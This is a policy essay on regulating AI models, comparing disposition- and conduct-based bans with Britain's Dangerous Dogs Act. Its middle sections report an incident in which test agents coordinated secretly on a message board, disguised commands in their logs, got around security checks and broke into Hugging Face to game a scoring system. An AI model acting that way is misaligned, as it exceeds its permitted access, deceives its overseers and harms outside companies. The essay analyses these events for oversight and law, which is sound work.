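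Supporters can also argue that the condition gives laboratories a financial reason to improve their tests. If a release would earn a laboratory £10 million a day, meeting the condition a month sooner would be worth about £300 million, which would pay for a lot of research on evaluation. Under Anthropic's draft, a laboratory would have less reason to look for worrying test results, because they would mainly help the government's case.

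But companies earn the reward by persuading auditors, whether or not their evidence is true. Westover adds that blocking dangerous releases discourages companies from giving models tasks on which the models might misbehave, such as hacking exercises. An auditor could reduce both problems by choosing the tests and requiring the company to report the ones that went badly.

A fixed delay avoids the objection completely. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a company file a digital fingerprint of each new version of an advanced model with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Westover also prefers simple delays for now, such as forbidding companies to use models less than six months old for AI research, because such delays can begin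 before anyone settles how to assess risk.

Such a rule could not keep a company waiting forever, and an auditor could enforce it by checking the date. But the restriction ends when the time runs out, even if the tests are inconclusive. The company could be using the imagined model internally on day 91, with its six attempts to hide a mistake still unexplained.

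## The Hugging Face break-in: rules triggered by what a system has done

A regulator could also wait until a model does something wrong and restrict it then. Wrongdoing should be easier to prove than a disposition, because investigators can examine what the model did. The best-documented example so far is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

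### What the agents did and why

OpenAI was running a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant to keep most of the agents apart and off the open internet. It used fewer safeguards than it does for its public products because it wanted to learn what the models could do.

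Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used a shared software store as a message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

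Most of the agents hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scoring system, rather than answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the secret string for any exercise. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scoring system would also check whether they had used the right weakness.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scoring system in 97 of them. It labelled this as the main motive for about 60, and getting solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents feared, so they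 could have earned full marks by handing in the strings they already had.

### Disposition, instructions or containment

Faulty instructions explain little of this. The agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness, and many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. That makes the case stronger evidence of a bad disposition than Anthropic's four incidents, in which evaluators had told Claude that its targets were simulated. A few agents held back. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to use credentials found in a hacked system to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). But the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

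The agents seem to have looked for help mainly when they had no honest way to succeed. The exercises' designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the specified way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

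That is only a partial excuse, because people also give agents impossible tasks outside tests. A customer may ask for a file that no longer exists, or a budget that cannot balance. An agent that breaks into another company when it gets stuck has a dangerous disposition, even if it behaves well whenever its task is possible.

Poor containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they tried. OpenAI's review of earlier training suggests the behaviour was more than a single lapse. An agent left the first note for other agents on May 12, two months before the break-in. Unauthorised communication and probing of computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training reinforced the probing. OpenAI believes the communication grew out of exercises that taught agents to work in teams.

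As evidence, the 700 attackers are closer to one case than to 700 independent ones, because nearly all of them were copies of one model and they read each other's messages. The rate of misbehaviour also depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, so well under a tenth took part. But among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The higher figure describes what the model tends to do once it has been in contact with other agents.

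A model's disposition can also look very different in a finished product. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A drop that size would take a hypothetical rate of 20% to below 0.2%. The lower rate is the relevant one for customers, though it could still mean nearly 2,000 break-ins in a million tasks of this kind. But a thief could run the model without ChatGPT's safeguards, so anyone worried about theft would care about the 20%.

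Wijk and colleagues did not try to determine what the model was disposed to do in general. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. They could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine and could redact their report, though they say the text notes any redaction important to their conclusions. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that no other industry would call this independent. One wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

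The amount of material was also a problem. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of the same model had joined the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had done something plainly malicious and deceptive.

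About 7% of the transcripts contained commands disguised so that the record showed one action while the computer carried out another. The examples investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents developed the technique to fool the scoring system rather than people. But a law based on conduct depends on reliable records, and a capable agent may be able to alter them.

The investigation is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did and fairly good evidence of why they did it. It is much weaker evidence of what the same model would do with tasks that can be completed, ordinary safeguards and no message board.

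### Acting before release

The research model's conduct came to light while OpenAI was still testing it, so a rule triggered by conduct could have prevented its release if OpenAI had wanted to release it. Such a rule can apply before a product harms its customers, but not before the system exists. In this case it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and took a limited amount of private data.

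A ban would also have to specify which systems it covered. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so a ban on that model alone would have changed nothing. The company could train a similar model by the same methods under a new name. A ban on every model that took part would have removed GPT-5.6 Sol from the market, even though its copies made up only about 5% of the agents involved.

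Legislators could extend the ban to later models from the same training process until the developer showed that it had fixed the cause. The developer would again have to prove something about disposition, but the claim would be narrower than general safety. Auditors could give the new model thousands of impossible tasks and see whether it stopped, asked for help or looked for a way out. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop safely in that situation.

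### Laws that require a report

Two American states already have laws triggered by what a model has done. Both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Another is a model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert" its controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring it out, and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

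The other two are model tampering or theft that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis.

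The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It replaces a broader text that legislators passed earlier, the Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final text | RAISE Act, 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident, or has facts to reasonably believe it occurred |
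| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Autonomous behaviour that no user requested | Only if it fits one of the four definitions | Only if it fits one of the four definitions | Yes, if it is evidence of an increased risk of critical harm |
| Ban on dangerous deployment | No | No | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |

The July break-in caused no known deaths or injuries, so it would not meet SB 53's loss-of-control clause, even though most people would say that OpenAI lost control of its agents. The deception clause fits better, since the agents disguised commands and worked around some of OpenAI's automated security checks. The exception for evaluations probably would not apply, because OpenAI designed the exercise to measure hacking, not to get models to deceive their developer.

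OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a check that did not exist, and that the episode did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The second argument would be awkward because OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions no human directed.

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20 and said so publicly the next day, well within either deadline if discovery came on July 20. But in late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board, as well as some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know what those signs meant. Under New York's wording, the 72 hours could start as soon as a company has enough facts for a reasonable belief, so the company could not gain time by declining to reach a conclusion. It is debatable whether the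 facts known in May would have been enough, since the agents had not yet attacked an outside company.

Neither state bans a model because of an incident. A developer that reports on time can keep running the system. In New York, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for each later violation. New York's 2025 text would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it would not have stopped ExploitGym, because its definition of deployment left out evaluation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a milder version in March 2026. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the signed version brought key definitions into line with California's.

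### Shutdown orders, a lawsuit and a European inquiry

A federal "kill switch" bill from July 2026 would allow orders to shut a system down, which neither state law does. If officials must first establish that a system has caused serious harm, such an order can only prevent further harm. They could act earlier, on warning signs, if the law required only a reasonable belief in serious danger, as the British superintelligence bill does for emergency directions.

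The July timeline shows how hard either would be. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until July 20. Until then, a government with the power to shut down AI systems would probably not have known which one to stop. An order could still have been useful, because the agents went on to attack OpenAI's internal systems and gained full control of a research cluster on July 19.

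California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Because the claim is about whether OpenAI took enough care, the state can win without proving that any model is misaligned.

OpenAI's account contains evidence that supports the state's case against the company. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but not in these evaluations. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In its defence, OpenAI can say that it had tested the containment and that the agents got through it by combining flaws nobody knew about.

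The scale of the attack was harder to foresee. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that she began the investigation mistakenly expecting a few separate escapes and an attempt to steal answers. If a specialist in AI risk could be that wrong after the event, OpenAI can reasonably say it did not foresee 700 agents cooperating. But the state may only need to show that OpenAI should have expected some agents to attack outside systems, which is a fairly obvious risk of a hacking test with reduced safeguards.

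The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, and that some lawyers thought the AI Act's research exemption covered such testing.

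The argument that the EU AI Act does not apply rests on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI never sold the research model, so the exclusion seems to cover it. The opposing argument is that the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, under the same paragraph, and the agents did reach the real world. But in the Act that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned a closed exercise.

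The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already released that model by July, so the test that month was not pre-market testing, and the company's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks from the model would apply. If that is right, the exemption protects OpenAI mainly for the model that did most of the damage.

The Act also comes closer than the state laws to a ban triggered by conduct. Since August the Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market as well as fine its provider. An incident could start an investigation that leads to a restriction, though the restriction would not be automatic.

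### How good a trigger conduct is

A system's conduct is better evidence of its disposition than its capability or training compute is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new systems are misaligned, the same share as in the earlier example. During testing, 40% of the misaligned systems do something seriously wrong, as do 2% of the others, perhaps because an exercise was badly designed. A ban triggered by such acts would cover 40 misaligned systems and 18 aligned ones.

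About 69% of the banned systems would then be misaligned, compared with 22.5% under the earlier capability trigger. For the ban to do more good than harm, the harm from a misaligned system would need to be only 0.45 times the benefit from a harmless one, instead of 3.4 times. The ban would also spare 882 of the 900 harmless systems. It would be easier to defend in court, since the developer of a banned system could not say that the system had done nothing.

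However, the ban would miss 60 of the 100 misaligned systems. About 6.4% of the systems with clean records would still be misaligned, down only from 10% of all systems.

The trigger also depends on someone noticing the bad conduct. A company that looks harder will find more of it, so a ban could punish the most careful developers and reward those that keep poor records. Publishing the findings carries a similar risk, since OpenAI's frank account could now help California's case. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

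Legislators can reduce developers' incentive to avoid detecting incidents by making monitoring compulsory and punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself. They can also accept reports from people other than the developer, as California and New York do. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it, which shows that victims can be useful witnesses. Outside reports help less when agents attack only their developer's own systems, because the developer is then the victim and may prefer to keep quiet.

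An incident can trigger a response milder than a ban. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A pause of a few hours causes little disruption, so it can be worthwhile even if most alerts are false. A regulator could similarly require a short automatic pause after a suspicious act and impose a longer restriction only after an investigation. But a pause helps only while people can still stop the system.

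### Whether small incidents come first

A ban triggered by what a system has done would be useless if the system's first serious act were to copy itself beyond anyone's reach or kill a large number of people. Supporters of such a ban can reply that smaller incidents will probably come first and give regulators time to act.

This reply depends on people detecting a minor violation before a catastrophic one happens. Suppose a system commits ten minor violations for every catastrophic one, in random order. The chance that the catastrophic one comes first is 1 in 11, or about 9%. If people detect only half of the minor violations, the chance that it comes before any detected one rises to 1 in 6, or about 17%. If the system deliberately avoids minor violations until it can succeed at a catastrophic one, the order is no longer random and there may be no warning.

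The events of 2026 give the reply some support. Before the agents attacked another company, they left notes for each other in May, reached the internet two weeks later, and gained control of the shared software store in June. On July 4 their activity overloaded the store. OpenAI treated this as an ordinary security problem, rebuilt the store, and erased the agents' message board without understanding what it was. The tests resumed on July 7, and the agents were communicating again within about a day. The warnings had lasted almost two months, but no one with the authority to stop the tests recognised them.

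A visible incident can make a developer more cautious without fixing the cause. In response to the break-in, OpenAI delayed its largest training runs, strengthened its containment and extended its monitoring. Another agent still escaped from a training environment in September, and the company paused training again.

These cases cannot show how often a serious act would come without warning, because people can count only the incidents they detect. They also involve agents that made little effort to hide from humans. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks the agents could easily have done more to deceive human investigators if they had not been so focused on the automated scoring system. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case was a single agent editing a test to make it pass. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation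 running inside an AI company, and is not sure there will be another warning this clear before it is too late.

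## Dangerous dog laws: breed as a stand-in for temperament

British law faces a similar problem with dogs. Nobody can tell by looking at a dog whether it will attack someone, and a law that waits for an attack may act only after a death. The *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* therefore combines a ban on certain types of dog with a rule about conduct and court assessments of individual dogs.

### How the Act works

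Section 1 bans pit bull terriers and Japanese tosas, and lets ministers add any other type that appears to be bred for fighting or to have the characteristics of a fighting type. Ministers added the Dogo Argentino and Fila Brasileiro in 1991 and the XL Bully, a large, muscular type, at the end of 2023. Nobody may breed, sell or give away these dogs, and anyone who keeps one without an exemption can go to prison for up to six months.

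"Type" depends on appearance, so a gentle dog with the wrong build is still banned. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Dangerous Dog Offences*, section 1 covers dogs with a substantial number of the banned breed's physical characteristics. The BBC's *What is the XL bully ban and how dangerous are the dogs?* explains that an XL Bully must also reach a minimum height.

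Section 3 covers dogs of every type. An owner commits an offence if their dog is dangerously out of control, which includes when people have reasonable grounds to fear that it will injure someone. Police can therefore act on threatening behaviour before a bite. The prosecution must show that something the owner did or failed to do contributed to the situation, but does not have to prove carelessness. An owner cannot avoid liability by saying that the dog had shown no sign of being dangerous. This is close to the strict liability that Hernandez wanted for AI companies. If the dog kills someone, the owner can go to prison for up to 14 years.

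Until 1997, a court that convicted someone of keeping a banned dog had to order the dog destroyed. Parliament then allowed courts to spare a dog if they were satisfied that it would not endanger the public. Since 2014, section 4 of the Act has required them to consider the dog's temperament, its past behaviour, and whether its owner is a "fit and proper person" to be in charge of it. A banned dog that the court spares must still get an exemption, normally within two months.

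| What the court must decide | Evidence | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the dog is of a banned type | Its physical characteristics | The accused must show that it is not |
| Whether it was dangerously out of control | Its behaviour on that occasion | The prosecution |
| Whether to spare it after a conviction for keeping a banned dog, or for an attack that injured someone | Its temperament and history, and its owner's fitness | The accused must show that it is not a danger |

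Unusually for criminal law, section 5(5) requires the court to presume that a dog is of a banned type if the prosecution alleges it, unless the accused shows otherwise. The judgment in *R v Knightsbridge Crown Court, ex parte Dunne; Brock v DPP* confirms that the accused must prove this on the balance of probabilities, so the owner loses if the expert evidence is evenly matched. The presumption concerns only the dog's type, so an owner who proves that a dog is not a pit bull does not also have to prove that it is friendly.

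### How well breed predicts behaviour

*Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (Morrill, Hekman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs, mostly in the United States, and collected genetic data on 2,155 of them. The researchers used answers to 117 questions to score the dogs on eight traits, including how comfortable they were with people and how easily something frightening or annoying provoked them. Among confirmed purebred dogs of 78 breeds, breed explained about 9% of the variation in behaviour on average. Breed was "almost uninformative" about how easily a dog was provoked, the trait closest to the Act's concern.

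Because breed explains only 9% of the variation in scores, predicting each dog's score from its breed's average instead of the average for all dogs reduces the typical error by only about 5% (√(1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.95). The differences between breeds also do not match the Act's list very well. American pit bull terriers were 1.4 times as likely as a randomly chosen dog to score in the top quarter for sociability with people, the same figure as for Labradors.

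Owners who believe a stereotype may report what they expect to see. Morrill and colleagues addressed this by studying mixed-breed dogs, whose ancestry is hard to guess. More than 26,000 volunteers guessed the ancestry of 30 such dogs and identified only 21% of it on average. Ancestry still explained about 9% of the variation in the traits of mixed-breed dogs, so the effect of breed seems to be real but small. These results also weaken the case for a law based on appearance, because looks are a poor guide to ancestry, which itself predicts little about temperament. *Increased Intake and Use of Euthanasia in Dog Shelters in the UK* notes that people commonly misclassify Staffordshire Bull Terriers, a legal breed, as dangerous dogs.

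However, these results describe ordinary pets. Fatal attacks are extremely rare, and a small difference in average temperament can matter more at the extremes. Suppose aggression follows a bell curve, and only dogs more than three standard deviations above the average are likely to attack someone seriously. About 1.3 dogs in 1,000 would be that aggressive. In a breed whose average was 0.3 standard deviations higher, about 3.5 in 1,000 would be. That is more than twice as many, but over 99% of the breed would still be below the threshold. The survey does not rule out a real difference in serious attacks, but it is good evidence that a ban based on breed is very over-inclusive.

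### Bites and deaths after a ban

In *The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites*, Nilson, Damsager and colleagues (2018) tracked emergency visits for dog bites at Odense University Hospital in Denmark over time, because they thought the usual methods of studying these laws were flawed. They concluded that banning certain breeds had a "highly limited effect".

British police figures do not show a fall in attacks after the XL Bully ban either. Keeping an XL Bully without an exemption became illegal in England and Wales on February 1, 2024. In the next five months, 27 police forces recorded 6,392 dog attacks, about 9% more than in the same period of 2023, according to The Independent's *Number of dog attacks rose after XL Bully ban*. The Independent's *UK dog attack injuries continue to rise despite XL bully ban* (2026) reports 29,400 attacks causing injury in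 2025, compared with 16,040 in 2020. *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement*, a 2026 paper on assessing bite risk, reports 30,539 such offences in England and Wales in 2023. The 2023 and 2025 totals may not cover the same forces, so the small drop between them is weak evidence of a decline.

Police Professional's *More than 4,500 XL Bully dogs seized by police since ban* nevertheless reports that the police chiefs' lead on dangerous dogs said the ban had "undoubtedly" reduced attacks. Attacks might have risen faster without it. Changes in recording may also hide an effect, since The Independent's *Revealed* suggests that new guidance for prosecutors accounts for part of the increase. The BBC notes that official figures do not break attacks down by type of dog, which makes it very hard to tell whether the ban reduced them.

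The government defends the ban mainly by pointing to deaths. Middlemiss (2025), in *A year on since the XL Bully ban*, writing as the government's chief vet, explains that it followed a rise in fatal attacks, many of which involved XL Bullies. This defence can be right even if the total number of bites never falls. Suppose a type makes up 1% of all dogs and bites as often as any other, but its bites are 20 times as likely to kill. Removing it would reduce bites by 1%, and deaths by

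(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99) ≈ 17%,

as long as its owners did not replace it with something equally dangerous. In a country with about ten deaths a year, that would save fewer than two lives a year, and it could take decades to distinguish the effect from chance.

Deaths fell at first. Vet Times' *XL bully ban repeats past failures says leading vet* reports official figures of 15 deaths in 2023 and eight by mid-November 2024, though a vet objected that the count depended partly on the dates of inquests. Even if the figures are accurate, a drop at least that large would happen by chance about one time in six with no change in the underlying risk. Ministers also acted after an unusually bad year, which is likely to be followed by a better one whatever the government does.

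The early figures also mostly reflect the effect of muzzles and leads. They cannot show what would happen if XL Bullies disappeared, because most of the dogs are still alive. Owners registered more than 50,000, according to Vet Times' *XL bully ban failing dogs RSPCA claims after surge in euthanasia*. These dogs must be neutered, so their number will shrink over the next decade.

The drawbacks are easier to see. Police seized more than 4,586 suspected banned dogs in England and Wales between February and September 2024, and ran out of kennel space. The RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, counted 714 suspected banned dogs put down in 2024 by only 18 of the 43 police forces. Mansfield (2026) reports in *Targeting XL Bully won’t solve dog aggression, new study warns* that critics such as the criminologist Lisa Sparkes would rather have the law address irresponsible ownership, training and socialisation.

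If XL Bullies had caused all 15 deaths in 2023, and only 50,000 of them existed, about one in 3,300 would have killed someone that year. By the rule used for AI systems, the ban would then be justified if preventing a death were worth more than about 3,300 times as much as a year with an XL Bully. That may well be true for future owners, who can get a different dog and lose only the extra value they place on an XL Bully. The ban is harder to justify for owners already attached to theirs, which is a good reason to treat existing dogs more gently than new ones.

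### Lessons for a ban on AI systems

The case for banning strong dogs resembles the case for banning capable AI systems. Ireland restricts 11 breeds, and *Dog bite injuries to humans and the use of breed-specific legislation* describes how the justification changed. These breeds were first thought to be more inclined to aggression, and the more recent argument is that they can inflict worse injuries. Breed can be justified as a proxy for strength even if it barely predicts temperament, because it identifies the dogs whose bad temper would matter most. But a legislature that relies on this argument should choose breeds by strength. Ireland's list includes German Shepherds and Rottweilers, while Britain's omits them because its test is whether a type was bred for fighting. Britain's list is therefore too narrow if the aim is to restrict strong dogs.

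Britain also used exemptions to soften a crude ban. Owners who registered an XL Bully before the deadline had to have it neutered and microchipped, insure it, and keep it muzzled and on a lead in public, but they did not have to prove that it had a good temperament. Defra's *Ban on XL Bully dogs* (2024), guidance from the department responsible, states that only a court can authorise a new exemption. A muzzle works whatever the dog's temperament, so the scheme could cover 50,000 dogs without assessing each one. Limits on an AI agent's access to money or the internet likewise work without an assessment of its disposition.

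Conditions of this kind can still have gaps. A rule requiring muzzles in public does not apply at home, where an XL Bully killed its owner in Accrington in August 2024. Defra's *New safety measures introduced to protect children around banned dog breeds* (2026) announced that from November 1, owners must not leave a child under 12 close to a banned dog in a private place without adult supervision. It also dropped the insurance requirement because the only available insurer had withdrawn. Aguirre's plan to make AI companies pay for harm could run into a similar problem if nobody would insure them.

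An individual exemption also depends on the owner, because a court may think that a dog is safe only with a careful one. The Crown Prosecution Service advises that courts should not let a banned dog go to a new owner who has had no previous contact with it, however suitable that person seems. An AI regulator could likewise approve a model for one company's use without approving it for every customer.

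Breeders can respond to a list of banned types by producing one that is not on it, much as gun makers did under the American assault weapons ban. The XL Bully, which is partly descended from pit bulls, stayed legal until more than 30 years after Parliament banned the pit bull. Even now, a breeder could select for dogs just under the minimum height. Ministers can add types without a new Act, but they added the XL Bully only after people had died and tens of thousands of the dogs were living in homes. An AI developer could change a model's design much faster than a breeder can change a dog.

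### Where dogs and AI systems differ

A court can often learn a lot about a dog. It may have lived with the same family for years, and neighbours, vets and postal workers can describe how it behaved when nobody was assessing it. A new AI model has no such history, and developers may replace it within months. People also know roughly what a dog can do, after living alongside dogs for thousands of years, but nobody knows this about a model more capable than any before it.

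Individual assessment makes the dog law fairer, but it would be much less reliable for some AI models, which can recognise a test and behave better because of it. A dog may behave differently in a police kennel than at home, but it does not know that its life depends on the assessment, and it cannot read about the test beforehand or pretend to be gentle until it is released.

A mistake about an AI model can also do harm on a larger scale. A dangerous dog cannot copy itself, it can usually attack only the people near it, and someone can restrain or kill it. Suppose courts exempt 1,000 dogs and are wrong about 1% of them. About ten dangerous dogs go home, and if some attack people, the courts can become stricter. Suppose instead that a regulator approves one AI model with a 1% chance of being wrong, and customers run 1,000 copies. The expected number of dangerous copies is also ten, but the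 copies share the same disposition, so it is likely that either none or all of them are dangerous. The regulator would probably see no problem, but if it did, it would have no smaller, earlier mistakes to learn from.
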